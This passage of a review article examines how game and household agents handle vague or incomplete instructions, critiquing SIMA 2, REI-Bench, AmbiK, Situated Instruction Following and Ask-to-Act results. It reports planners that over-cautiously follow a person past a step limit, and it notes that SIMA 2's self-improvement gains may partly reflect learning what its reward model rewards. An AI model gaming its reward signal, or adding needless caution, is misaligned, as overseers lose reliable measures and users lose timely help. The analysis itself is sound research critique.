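SIMA 1's 31% comes from the new, harder evaluation, so it doesn't mean the agent got worse after the No Man's Sky comparison. The human players had experience with the games, but some time limits were as short as three seconds. Bolton and colleagues attribute most of the players' difficulties to inattention at the start, delays in the system and the fine control that the games demand, and don't list unclear instructions among the causes. SIMA 2's near-human score is therefore weak evidence about whether it can interpret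 requests as well as people do.

Without training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, despite considerable work on their prompts. Gemini Pro can surely interpret "open the map", so most of its failures must have come in translating instructions into the right movements. That can't explain all of SIMA 1's failures, because SIMA 1 had trained on gameplay but could handle a much narrower range of language. SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's score after changes to the language model, the data and the training method, but the results don't separate the effects of these changes.

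SIMA 2 also did better than SIMA 1 in games it had never practised. It completed at least some attempts at 26 of 50 kinds of Minecraft task, while SIMA 1 did so for only two. First-time human players completed about 19% of a sample of these tasks, and about 32% of a sample from ASKA, a Viking game. They had written instructions for the controls and basic mechanics, but no help with particular tasks. They were told the whole goal but lacked knowledge of the game, which a person can get by exploring.

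### Demonstrations of conversation

The paper's most natural-sounding requests appear in demonstrations. When a user tells SIMA 2 to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato", the agent infers that this means the red one. When another user asks what some egg-shaped objects are made of, the agent walks over, reads the text on the screen and reports that they are plants containing carbon. It also follows instructions in several languages, interprets an axe emoji and a tree emoji as a request to chop down a tree, and finds an object from a sketch.

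These examples test unusual wording more than missing information. If only one house in view is red, the tomato instruction identifies it as well as "go to the red house". If two were red, the agent would need to notice that the description fits both and decide whether to ask.

Bolton and colleagues write that SIMA 2 can ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous, but they don't report how often it asks, whether it asks unnecessary questions, or whether the answers help it succeed. They also warn that the agent has a short memory and that its instructions are often tied to the immediate task rather than to what the user said earlier, which could be a problem for corrections such as "no, the blue one".

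For two demonstrations that rely more on conversation, the team paired SIMA 2 with Gemini Pro, which periodically reviewed recent video and sent the agent instructions. One was a game of 21 questions in which the user thought of an object in the video game, and the combined agent explored and asked questions until it found the answer. This shows that the combined agent can use answers to guide its search. But the rules of 21 questions required it to ask, so the demonstration doesn't show whether it would notice by itself that a request was incomplete.

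In the other, the user began with "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you". The agent then moved left when told to go right. When the user finished with "Was nice to play!", the agent replied that it had not enjoyed playing. The user had not said whether the rule covered friendly remarks as well as commands, and the agent applied it to both. This is harmless in a playful demonstration, and may even be what the user wanted.

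An ordinary Gemini model may be good at spotting ambiguity in text, but game training may weaken that skill. After training, SIMA 2 scored about 15% lower than the original model on a mathematics test and about 20% lower on a science test. Bolton and colleagues consider these losses modest, but they ran no comparable test of how well the model recognises unclear requests.

### Tasks set by a model

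SIMA 2 can also practise without human instructions. The announcement, Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), presents this self-improvement as one of the agent's most exciting new abilities. The loop has four steps:

1. A Gemini model looks at the current state of the game and sets a task that the agent can probably achieve from there.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and scores it from 0 to 100. It considers whether the agent completed the task and whether it did anything unnecessary. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
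4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts and tries again.

The second Gemini model is a reward model. The team adjusted the model's scoring prompt so that its scores would agree with human preferences on a small set of videos.

The team first tried the loop in ASKA on a fixed set of tasks chosen by people rather than by a model. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it passed the threshold on all of them and scored higher on average than experienced human players. The same reward model supplied both the training signal and these scores, so some of the gain could come from learning what that model rewards. A separate trial suggests that at least part of the gain is real. After practising on tasks set by Gemini, the agent followed a person's instructions and progressed far enough to build a shelter within an hour, further than the original SIMA 2 got.

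The loop also worked in Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds. SIMA 2 practised tasks in urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. It then also improved on most of the test tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom.

Instructions in this loop can easily be imprecise. One fixed task, "Gather the berries", doesn't specify how many. But a person who leaves out a detail usually still cares about it, and the loop has no equivalent. The task setter generates an instruction and the reward model scores the video against it, so there is no further goal that the words fail to express.

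If Gemini writes "pick up the mug" when three mugs are in view, picking up any of them will probably count as success, as in a scripted task. Asking which one could even lower the score, if the reward model rates the question as unnecessary. The paper doesn't describe any step in which the task setter answers questions. More rounds of this practice could therefore make the agent better at acting but less likely to ask.

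The loop could include real omissions if the task setter selected a particular mug and passed that choice to the reward model, but the agent received it only if it asked. The household tasks in Ask-to-Act come from a generator that withholds details in this way.

### Requests from Minecraft players

A small study from Microsoft comes closer to measuring how much unclear requests matter in a game. In *MineNPC-Task*, Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues (2026) had eight experienced Minecraft players work alongside an agent that used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. The players did guided exercises and a task of their choice. Unlike SIMA, the agent acted by writing short programs, so it had to produce working code instead of controlling a mouse.

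The agent split each request into about three to five subtasks and listed the information each one required. If something was missing, it could ask one question. In an example of how the system should work, a player asks for a pickaxe, and the agent asks whether to bring the iron or the diamond one. It then stores the answer as a preference for similar requests.

Across 44 tasks with 216 subtasks, the agent failed 71 subtasks, or 33%. The paper sorts 52 of the failures into categories:

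| Problem | Failures |
|---|---|
| Faulty code | 24 |
| Missing or misused tools | 10 |
| Ambiguous or unclear meaning | 7 |
| References such as "the block I'm looking at" | 6 |
| Shifting or poorly defined destinations | 5 |
| No category given | 19 |

Unclear meanings and references account for 13 failures, or 18% of the total. Including the failures involving destinations raises the share to 25%. If the 19 uncategorised failures were all misunderstandings too, which seems unlikely, the share would be about half. Mohan Doss and colleagues describe these as recurring patterns and don't claim to have established the causes.

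These failures occurred even though the agent could ask clarifying questions. The study didn't test a version of the agent that couldn't ask, so we don't know how many misunderstandings the questions prevented. Five of the eight players eventually completed a task that had failed, by simplifying it, clarifying details or guiding the agent by hand, for example with coordinates. One player complained about having to repeat corrections: "If I correct it once, it should remember next time."

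"The block I'm looking at" is hard for an agent to interpret because the player and the agent have separate bodies and views. SIMA's setters and solvers shared one screen, so the solver could see whatever the setter referred to in the middle of it. An agent trained on these recordings might struggle when its user stands somewhere else in the game.

### Fixed goals and changing ones

Other game benchmarks from 2026 are mostly designed for clear goals and reliable scores. *GameWorld* (2026) gives each task an instruction, a starting state and a target metric. In *MineExplorer* (2026), language models design Minecraft tasks, and one of the models looks for tasks that depend on obscure knowledge, such as an unusual crafting recipe. This check makes the tasks fairer to agents that don't know the game, but it doesn't cover details that a speaker has left out.

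The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also discusses ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract games without written instructions. An agent has to learn the rules by trying things out, and has no user whose wishes it could misread.

Researchers have more directly tested how agents handle instructions that change during a task, though outside commercial games. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) introduces InterruptBench, in which a simulated user adds, revises or withdraws a requirement while an agent is carrying out a task on a website. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) gives a navigating agent a new task before it has finished the old one. The agent has to complete the new task and then resume the old one from wherever it has ended up. According to the paper, existing benchmarks for embodied navigation don't test this systematically.

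A correction can also be wrong, as when a TEACh Commander gave the wrong location for a mug. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) tests how agents handle true and false corrections in a text-only household world. A program writes a true claim about where an object is and a matching false one that names another place the agent can reach. It phrases the claims neutrally, as doubts, or with authority. Because half the claims are false, an agent that always obeys will go to the wrong place half the time. To do better, it has to weigh the user's claim against what it has already seen.

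## REI-Bench, AmbiK and Situated Instruction Following: tests with vague wording written in

TEACh and IGLU recorded unclear instructions as they came up, so we can't tell how well the agents would have done if the same people had spoken clearly. Three household benchmarks include unclear wording by design. *REI-Bench* (Jiang, Zhou and Yang, 2025) replaces the names of objects with pronouns and descriptions. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) removes a detail from each of 1,000 kitchen instructions. In *Situated Instruction Following* (Min and colleagues), the meaning of a request depends on where the speaker walks next. Planners built on language models did much worse with REI-Bench's indirect wording than with the clear wording, but some of the rewrites also changed the task.

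### What a clear version adds

A planner that fails at "put a heated one in the sink" may not know what "one" means, or it may not know how to heat a potato. If researchers also test it on "put a heated potato in the sink", with the same room and the same success check, they can subtract:

effect of wording = success with the clear version − success with the vague version.

If a planner completes 45 of 100 tasks with clear wording and 25 with vague wording, the vague wording accounts for 20 of its 75 failures and something else causes the other 55. The Playhouse and TEACh scores don't separate these two kinds of failure.

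The subtraction works only if the rewording doesn't change the task. It also can't show whether the planner missed a clue or had no clue to find. If three mugs are in view and nothing else identifies the right one, changing "the red mug" to "the mug" makes even a perfect listener succeed only a third as often. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a version in which the missing detail is available somewhere else, such as earlier in the conversation or in the answer to a question.

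### REI-Bench: "a heated one"

Jiang and colleagues took household tasks from ALFRED and kept those that one planner could already complete. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, then turned each task into the last request in a conversation between a woman called Alice and her home robot. It wrote the references to objects at three levels:

- **Explicit:** Alice names the object throughout.
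- **Mixed:** her final request uses a pronoun or description, but the earlier conversation still names the object.
- **Implicit:** the earlier conversation is indirect too, apart from the first mention.

The conversations also come in three kinds. The standard kind keeps everything relevant to the task. The "noised" kind adds a person or brand with a misleading name, such as Mug Star or Cushion King. The "short" kind has the misleading names and drops some of the useful references. Combining each level with each kind gives nine conditions.

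In one conversation, Alice has decided to make a baked potato and talks about butter and herbs. The explicit version ends with "put a heated potato in the sink", and the other versions end with "put a heated one in the sink". A person would understand that "one" means the potato, but a planner took it to mean a plate. An attempt succeeds if the planner's steps complete the original task in AI2-THOR, a household simulator.

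The main tests covered six small language models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. Jiang and colleagues chose small models because a robot may have to run its model on board. They combined the models with four planning frameworks into 12 planners. One framework, SayCan, has the language model pick feasible steps one at a time.

### Where the 36.9 comes from

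The abstract reports "success rate drops of up to 36.9%". These are percentage points, and they include more than the effect of vague wording. The figure matches the results for Llama 3.1 8B with SayCan, which was also the planner that selected the tasks. Its success rates, in percent, were:

| Conversation before the request | Explicit | Mixed | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
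| Standard | 46.9 | 30.1 | 22.1 |
| Noised | 45.2 | 29.7 | 21.2 |
| Short | 50.3 | 28.8 | 20.8 |

The drop from 57.7 to 20.8 is 36.9 points, or 64% of the planner's original successes. But 57.7 is the score for a clear request with no conversation before it. Adding the short conversation lowers the score by 7.4 points, even with every object still named. Jiang and colleagues report that vagueness lowers scores by 7.4 to 36.9 points, so the low end of their range comes from a condition with no vague wording. If the conversation stays the same and only the wording changes from explicit to implicit, the drop is between 24 and 30 points.

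The top row also shows that the planner was using the conversation, since its success rate on "a heated one" was very low without the conversation and roughly doubled with it. The misleading names made little difference.

The 57.7% is itself surprisingly low, since this planner had completed all of these tasks during selection and might have come close to 100% with clear wording. Some of those earlier successes may have been lucky. GPT-4o-mini had also rephrased the clear requests to sound more natural, adding lines such as "No, I think that covers everything", and this may have lowered the planner's score as much as the vague references did.

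### Did the task stay the same?

In some of the published examples, the clear and mixed versions ask for different tasks. One clear request is "please examine a credit card by the light of a tall lamp". In the mixed version, Alice asks the robot to "check underneath the tall illuminated fixture for my misplaced card". A planner that looked under the lamp as asked would fail.

In another pair, the clear version tells the robot to turn on a lamp while holding a pen. The implicit version replaces the pen with "a writing instrument", and Alice adds that "anything will do for now". A pencil in the room would fit her words but would presumably fail a check that looks for a pen.

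In a third pair, "carry the purple pillow while turning on the lamp" becomes "transport the lavender cushion while illuminating the light fixture". The new wording leaves nothing out and tests whether the planner can handle some unusual synonyms. GPT-4o-mini with SayCan failed it.

Jiang and colleagues filtered the data by counting the explicit and indirect expressions in each example, which can't detect whether the task itself has changed. They don't say how many examples have this problem, so the 24 to 30 points are best treated as an upper estimate of how much this planner loses because of indirect references. Human volunteers also planned a random sample of the tasks. Scoring the planners only on the items that people solved would remove many of the faulty ones.

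### Wrong object or wrong steps

Jiang and colleagues sorted the failures into two types. In an object omission, the planner doesn't identify the right object. In an execution error, it has the right object but doesn't produce a complete sequence of steps. For GPT-4o-mini with the standard conversation, the shares of all attempts were:

| Wording | Object omission | Execution error | All failures |
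|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 7.1% | 47.9% | 55.0% |
| Mixed | 37.0% | 37.1% | 74.1% |
| Implicit | 46.2% | 29.5% | 75.7% |

As the wording gets vaguer, the planner more often fails before execution, which makes execution errors seem rarer. Among attempts with the right object, about 52% failed with explicit wording and 55% with implicit wording. So for this model, indirect wording made it harder to find the object but had little effect on the steps after that.

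In the table, GPT-4o-mini failed more than half the tasks when every object was named, mostly because of faulty plans. Nearly all of the extra failures under vaguer wording appeared once the final request became indirect, even though the conversation still contained the object's name.

In one failure, Alice asked the robot to chill "the outer layer of the sandwich" after talking about bread, cabbage and apple slices. The planner correctly picked up the bread, but then put it down and turned to the lettuce.

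### Restating the task first

Jiang and colleagues found that a language model could often identify what "the heated one" referred to when asked directly. They concluded that the model understands the reference but neglects it while planning. Their remedy, Task-Oriented Context Cognition, has the model restate the request clearly and concisely, then plan from that restatement in a separate step.

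Restating the task raised success by an average of 6.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B with SayCan. The gain was largest where the wording was already clear. With the standard conversation, success rose from 46.9% to 59.0% for explicit requests, slightly above the score with no conversation. For implicit requests it rose from 22.1% to 29.3%, so the gap between clear and vague wording grew from about 25 points to 30. Restating the task seems to be a good way to remove chatter, but it recovers only a small part of the success lost to indirect wording.

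Even with a separate step to identify the objects before planning, the planner missed the object in 40% of implicit requests, compared with 17% of explicit ones. This fits poorly with the explanation that the model understands the references but gets distracted by planning, since a step with no planning to do should have found most of the objects. The model may be worse at resolving references than the direct questions suggested, or some references may have no clear answer.

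Restating the task worked better than the alternatives Jiang and colleagues tried, which were warning the planner about vague references, asking it to reason step by step before planning, and giving it worked examples. With the standard conversation, none of these alternatives changed the score for implicit requests by more than about a point. But restating the task made DeepSeekMath, a model trained for mathematics, succeed less often.

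### AmbiK: should the robot ask?

AmbiK tests whether a planner notices that an instruction is missing something. Each item lists the objects in a kitchen and gives a clear task, an ambiguous version of it, and a question and answer that would resolve the ambiguity. One kitchen has a plastic food storage container and a glass one. The clear task is "Fill the glass food storage container with honey for convenient storage", and the ambiguous one is "Fill the food storage container with honey."

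Ivanova and colleagues drew up a list of more than 750 kitchen items and foods and sampled from it to make 1,000 kitchens. Mistral, a language model, wrote a clear task for each. ChatGPT then proposed three ambiguous versions, and people on the team chose one, corrected it if necessary and sorted it by the knowledge needed to resolve it:

| Type | Share | Example of an ambiguous task | Should the robot ask? |
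|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 42% | Put chopped vegetables in "a mixing bowl", when there is a large one and a small one | Always |
| Common sense | 42.5% | Crack "two eggs" into the blender, when there are chicken eggs and goose eggs | Usually not |
| Safety | 15.5% | "Heat up some water" for tea, without mentioning the kettle | Usually not |

The guidelines told annotators to settle borderline cases by considering whether they would need to ask for clarification if a stranger gave them the task. Most people, for example, wouldn't ask whether to wash the vegetables for a salad. The shares in the table don't estimate how common each type is in real kitchens, because annotators had to choose a safety version whenever ChatGPT had written an adequate one.

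This sorting is useful because a missing detail doesn't always call for a question. A robot that asks which appliance to boil water in has noticed a missing detail, but its owner doesn't want to be asked about it. AmbiK's main score for asking therefore gives credit for a question only on preference tasks.

### Conformal prediction

The methods that Ivanova and colleagues tested rely mainly on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's confidence into a set of plausible answers. KnowNo, a robot-planning method from 2023, applies it as follows. A language model proposes several possible next actions, labelled A to D, and assigns each a probability. Then:

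1. Take n calibration tasks for which the right action is known. For each, record the score s = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave the right action.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. To include the right action at least 80% of the time, take the score at position 0.8 × (n + 1), rounded up, and call it q. With 100 calibration tasks, this is the 81st score.
3. For a new task, keep every action with a probability of at least 1 − q.
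4. If one action remains, carry it out. If several remain, ask.

Suppose q is 0.75, so the cutoff is 0.25. For "the food storage container", the model assigns 0.55 to the glass container and 0.40 to the plastic one. Both stay in the set, so the robot asks. For the clear version, the model assigns 0.95 to the glass container, so the robot goes ahead.

The guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the calibration tasks, and it depends on the model having proposed the right action. It is also an average over all tasks. If half the tasks are clear, a method can reach 80% by including the right action in every clear task and in only 60% of the ambiguous ones.

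### Always, never or at random

Ivanova and colleagues calibrated each method on 100 tasks, half of them ambiguous, and tested it on 800. They used KnowNo, a variant called LAP that also considers whether each action is feasible, and LofreeCP, which samples the model repeatedly and looks at how often each answer comes up. A good method would ask on preference tasks and rarely otherwise. These are some of the shares of tasks on which the methods asked:

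| Method and model | Clear | Preferences | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama 3 8B | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| LofreeCP, Llama 2 7B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| LofreeCP, Llama 3 8B | 75% | 77% | 77% | 81% |

None of these methods asked noticeably more often when the robot needed to know a preference. KnowNo with GPT-4 never asked, which would be right for 79% of AmbiK's 2,000 tasks, since only the 420 ambiguous preference tasks call for a question. IGLU's classifiers had the same problem, because never asking would also be right for most of its instructions.

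Another score measures how often the ambiguous version in each pair had the larger set of plausible actions. *AmbiK* states in its text that only LofreeCP reached 10%, but its table gives KnowNo between 16% and 40% when a single model performed every step. The highest score is 44%, for LofreeCP with Llama 3 8B. Even that may mean little, because if both set sizes were random numbers from one to four, the ambiguous version would have the larger set 37.5% of the time.

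Ivanova and colleagues blame overconfidence, especially in the GPT models, which put nearly all their probability on one option. Calibration is supposed to correct for this by giving a model that is often confidently wrong a lower cutoff and therefore larger sets. In these tests, the sets stayed small and rarely contained what the user wanted. KnowNo with GPT-4 covered only 9% of the keywords for the intended action on clear tasks and 2% on preference tasks. Keyword coverage isn't directly comparable to the 80% target, but such a wide gap suggests that the right action was often missing from the options.

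A simpler method without conformal prediction, in which the model names one action and labels itself certain or uncertain, did better on this measure. With GPT-4, it covered 69% of keywords on clear tasks and 33% on preference tasks. That drop of about half is roughly what guessing between two containers would produce. The planner never receives an answer to its question, so a method that names a single action can't do much better on preference tasks, however well the model understands English.

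KnowNo looked much stronger on its own data, a set of 300 simple one-step tasks. When Ivanova and colleagues repeated that experiment with GPT-3.5, KnowNo succeeded in 79% of tasks and asked for help in 85%. Only 170 of the 300 tasks were ambiguous, so it must have asked about many clear ones too.

The models in AmbiK's tests date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be better at recognising which details matter. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) reuses AmbiK's preference pairs in tests of three small models. It starts from a penalty for each mistake, 5 for acting on an ambiguous instruction and 1 for asking about a clear one. If an instruction is clear with probability p and otherwise ambiguous, the expected penalty is 5(1 − p) for acting and p for asking, so the robot should act only if p is above 5/6.

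To estimate p, the system samples the model ten times and also uses the model's own ratings of how ambiguous, infeasible or risky the instruction is. On household instructions, the average penalty was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for a direct prompt, a prompt that stated the penalties, and an unguarded agent. But the system needed eleven generations for each decision instead of one. Some instructions were also impossible or unsafe, so the lower penalty doesn't show how much better the system was at spotting ambiguity.

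### Situated Instruction Following: watch where the person goes

A robot in *Situated Instruction Following* can't ask, but it can follow the speaker and see what they do. It first explores a house. Some objects then move without its knowledge, and it receives one of three kinds of task:

- In a **static task**, the object it needs and the destination stay put.
- In a **moved-object task**, the person has taken the object somewhere and gives a hint, such as that they are washing their face.
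- In a **moving-person task**, the robot has to bring something to a person who is walking to another room.

If the person says they will be in the bathroom and the house has two bathrooms, the robot can wait to see which one they enter. If there is only one, following them wastes time. The robot has 600 steps to put the object in the right place or hand it over. In a moving-person task with a clear destination, it fails if it follows the person for more than 50 steps.

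Min and colleagues tested two planners in 2024. Reasoner used GPT-4o and revised its plan as it went, and Prompter used GPT-3.5 and planned once at the start. The scores below, for new houses in the test set, run from 0 to 100 and penalise detours much as TEACh's did:

| Planner | Vision and handling | Static | Moved object | Moving person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plan supplied | Perfect | 98 | 100 | 100 |
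| Correct plan supplied | Realistic | 36 | 47 | 55 |
| Reasoner | Perfect | 81 | 52 | 38 |
| Reasoner | Realistic | 20 | 16 | 13 |
| Prompter | Perfect | 56 | 32 | 25 |
| Prompter | Realistic | 19 | 7 | 13 |

Reasoner lost more than half its score when the person moved, even with perfect vision. With realistic vision, it did badly at everything and most of the difference disappeared. An agent that can't recognise a cup will fail whether or not it knows which cup to bring, so weak perception can hide a problem with understanding, and can also be mistaken for one.

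The static tasks aren't clear twins of the others, since the scene changes along with the language. Human reviewers did mark which of the moved-object and moving-person tasks were ambiguous, and the comparison produced an odd result. These are success rates on the validation tasks with perfect vision:

| Planner | Moved object, clear | Moved object, ambiguous | Moving person, clear | Moving person, ambiguous |
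|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoner | 72% | 77% | 15% | 75% |
| Prompter | 58% | 31% | 4% | 65% |

Both planners did far better when the person's destination was ambiguous than when it was clear. On clear tasks, they often treated the evidence about the destination as insufficient, even when only one room was possible, and followed the person past the 50-step limit. The low scores on these tasks come from excessive caution and depend heavily on that limit. A robot can interpret a request correctly and still be slow, and perhaps annoying, because it follows its owner to the only bathroom before fetching the cup.

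Prompter scored 65% on ambiguous moving-person tasks but 4% on clear ones, which shows that it was following almost everyone. In a benchmark without clear tasks, the 65% would have looked like skill at reading people.

### What text leaves out

AmbiK is text only, and its kitchens are lists of objects with no information about where anything is. In a real kitchen, the glass container might be open on the counter next to the honey while the plastic one is at the back of a cupboard, and few people would need to ask which one to use. AmbiK also includes no earlier conversation. If someone has just asked for the ceramic cup, "put the cup on the table" is clear, but it still counts as ambiguous in the dataset.

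REI-Bench includes a conversation and runs the plan in a simulator, but its planners work from text and choose ready-made steps such as "find a fridge". Jiang and colleagues leave out expressions that depend on the speaker's position, such as "the book on the right side". People in the same room as a robot could point, which would make some vague requests easier to understand than they are in writing.

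*A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity- and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding* (2026) adds a photograph to each instruction. One model uses the photograph to decide whether to ask a question. A simulated user answers from a stored reply or says it doesn't know, and another model rewrites the instruction before planning begins. This resembles REI-Bench's restating step, but the system can also get information missing from the original instruction. The output is a plan, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a robot could carry it out.

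### Do people talk like this?

None of the three benchmarks compares its wording with recordings of people instructing a robot at home. Jiang and colleagues cite research that found about 20% of references in news text to be descriptive, and suggest that the share is higher in everyday speech. They took examples for their substitutions from OntoNotes, a large annotated text collection. This evidence supports the claim that people often refer to things indirectly, but it doesn't show that they use phrases like "tall illuminated fixture". The prompt for the conversations also required every turn to have at least 20 words, while TEACh's Commanders typed things like "fill the mug with coffee".

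Ivanova and colleagues cite the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, by which people say as much as the listener needs and no more. They also cite a finding that clarifications make up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of exchanges where one person instructs another. Their reviewers chose versions they thought could come up with a real robot and agreed with each other more than 95% of the time, but all three were members of the team. AmbiK's ambiguous tasks average 21 words and often begin with "Kitchen Robot, please", and someone speaking that formally would probably also say which container they wanted.

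*Situated Instruction Following* is based on the theory of common ground. Its situations are believable, since people ask for things while walking out of a room, but its sentences come from a short list of templates.

Researchers could also start with vague requests and have someone who knows the task write a clear version of each. They could take the vague requests from TEACh, which has thousands of requests that people typed while trying to get a chore done, including some that led the Follower to ask "which table?" The vague half of each pair would then come from someone who left something out unintentionally, although TEACh's chores would still limit what people asked for.

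## Ask-to-Act and LHAW: generating incomplete tasks automatically

A program can produce incomplete requests much faster than researchers can collect them from people. It starts from an ordinary scripted task and removes part of the instruction:

1. The program writes a task with a complete goal, such as putting the green cup on the coffee table.
2. It deletes a detail, so the agent reads only "Put the cup on the coffee table".
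3. The success function still checks for the green cup.
4. A simulated user has the complete goal and answers the agent's questions.

This solves several problems from the earlier cases. The program has a record of the intended cup, whereas raters in the Playhouse didn't know what the setter had meant and had to accept any result that fitted the words. Agents can also ask questions and get answers, which they couldn't do in IGLU's building track. The original instruction also serves as the clear version in a matched pair.

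Ask-to-Act uses automatically generated incomplete tasks to train household agents, and LHAW uses them to test agents on office, software and tool-use tasks. In both, agents usually did better when they could ask questions. But a language model answered those questions from a stored goal, and a person giving an instruction may not have a definite goal in mind.

### Ask-to-Act: which cup?

*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ask-to-Act, a task in which a simulated robot has to fetch one particular object and put it in a given place. The figures below are from April 2025 and may differ from those in the paper's latest revision.

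The tasks take place in 83 simulated home layouts, 63 for training and 20 for testing, with 42 categories of object. Each home contains several objects that fit the instruction, and the program picks one as the target. The objects can differ in five ways:

| Difference | Example | A useful question |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | A blue, a white and an orange shoe | "Is it the blue shoe?" |
| Location | Red cups on two tables and a counter | "Is the object on the kitchen counter?" |
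| Size | A large and a small red bowl | "Is it the small bowl?" |
| Attribute and location | Cups of several colours in several places | One about colour, then one about place |
| Size, with attribute or location | Large and small bowls in two colours | One about colour, then one about size |

The agent can ask only about an attribute, a location or a size. The simulated user, a language model given a text description of the home and the target object, answers yes or no. Ramrakhya and colleagues restricted the questions because checking answers to open-ended ones is an unsolved problem. The restriction also let them work out the answers before training, so they didn't have to run a second language model during it.

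The agent sees through the robot's camera and has to search the home. It acts by choosing from 116 ready-made skills, such as going to the coffee table or picking up a named object, instead of controlling the robot's arm or legs directly. The simulator carries out these skills reliably, so failures can't be due to clumsy movement.

### Rewarding useful questions

Ramrakhya and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision, a small model that handles text and images, by reinforcement learning for 50 million steps. At that scale, having people answer the questions would have been impractical. The reward at each step was

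rₜ = r₁[success] + r₂[subgoal] + r₃[useful question] − r₄[over budget] − r₅.

Each bracket is 1 if the event happens at that step and 0 otherwise. A subgoal is an intermediate goal, such as picking up the right cup. The last term is a small penalty for every step, which encourages the agent to finish quickly.

Another language model, Llama 3, determines which questions are useful. It receives the target in advance and lists the best sequences of questions. For example, suppose there are four cups of different colours on one table and the answer to "Is it the red cup?" is no. Asking about the blue cup is useful, but asking whether the cup is on the table isn't. The rewards for useful questions add up to 1, so if a task requires two, each earns 0.5. The agent also loses reward for every question beyond its budget, which by default is the minimum number the task requires.

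An agent rewarded only for completing the task never succeeded and never asked a question. We may learn little about asking from this failure, because an untrained agent is unlikely to search, ask, fetch and place in the right sequence by chance, so it may never have received the reward. An agent rewarded for subgoals as well as for completing the task succeeded in 34.9% of tasks in new homes, compared with 89.8% for an agent that was also rewarded for useful questions. Withholding a detail gave the agent a reason to ask, but it learned to ask well only when the program also rewarded good questions.

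Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained agents with larger question budgets, up to four above the minimum. Those agents succeeded more often but asked more questions. A designer could set the budget to suit each owner, since some people would rather answer another question than get the wrong cup.

### Results in new homes and harder tasks

The main comparison was with GPT-4o. Some versions received a text description of the home instead of camera images, and some also saw worked examples. These are success rates in percent. "New homes" have tasks like those in training, and "harder tasks" take place in new homes and require more questions:

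| Agent | What it received | New homes | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Full description of the home | 56.1 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o with examples | Full description of the home | 96.2 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4o with examples | Description of what it had found so far | 61.8 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | Camera images | 25.2 | 19.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, imitation | Camera images | 48.2 | 34.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, reinforcement learning | Camera images | 89.8 | 65.2 |

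The abstract reports a lead of 19.1 to 40.3 points over all baselines, which doesn't match the table. Among agents that had to search the home, the trained agent beat the next best by 28 points in new homes and by 16 on the harder tasks. It lost to GPT-4o when GPT-4o was given a full description and examples.

Much of the difficulty for GPT-4o came from searching. With examples and a full description, it rarely failed, but when it had to find the objects first, its success rate fell by 34 points in new homes and 45 on the harder tasks. Some of those failures may still have involved poor questions, since an agent that has found only two of four cups can't know what to ask.

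The harder tasks have more objects to tell apart. For example, tasks that depend on an attribute have two candidates in training and three or four in the harder set. The missing details are of the same kinds as in training, and the same types of question resolve them. The 65.2% is therefore evidence that the agent can handle longer versions of familiar problems, but not of what it would do if someone left out how many cups they wanted or where to put them.

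The agent that learned by imitation had an unusual weakness, perhaps because its demonstrations seldom showed what to do after a "no". A program generated the 40,000 or so demonstrations using a language model that was given the target and wrote questions to identify it. The model could easily name the right object first and so seldom get "no" for an answer. Ramrakhya and colleagues suggest instead that the agent asked too few questions. That explanation fits the harder tasks, where it asked 0.8 times the minimum, but not the new homes, where it asked 1.5 times the minimum.

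### A score for asking efficiently

A second score combines success with the number of questions. If K is the minimum number of questions for the task,

ARS = [success] / (1 + |relevant questions − K| + irrelevant questions).

An agent that succeeds with exactly K relevant questions scores 1. One question too many or too few halves the score, and failure scores 0.

Luck affects this score, so even an ideal agent can't expect a perfect one. If three mugs differ only in colour and an ideal agent asks about one colour at a time, the first answer is yes one time in three. Otherwise the agent needs a second question. If K is 1, because one lucky question can be enough, the agent averages 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. If K is 2, it loses marks when the first answer is yes and averages 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6.

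The trained agent averaged 63.2% in new homes and 32.4% on the harder tasks. GPT-4o, given examples and only a partial description, scored 32.2% on the harder tasks, so the trained agent's higher success rate there gave it almost no advantage once questions were counted. The trained agent asked about two and a half times the minimum number of questions on both sets of tasks.

Ramrakhya and colleagues also report the number of questions divided by K, which makes sense only if every task requires at least one question. An agent that always asks something is therefore never wrong to ask. According to research that Ivanova and colleagues cite, clarifications are much rarer between people. To learn when not to ask, the agent would also need tasks with only one cup, or with several cups where any would do.

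### LHAW: deleting details from longer tasks

*LHAW* (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows; Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies deletion to tasks that can take an agent dozens or hundreds of actions. The tasks aren't embodied and come from three existing benchmarks: TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company; SWE-Bench Pro, which involves repairing real software; and MCP-Atlas, in which agents choose and use online tools.

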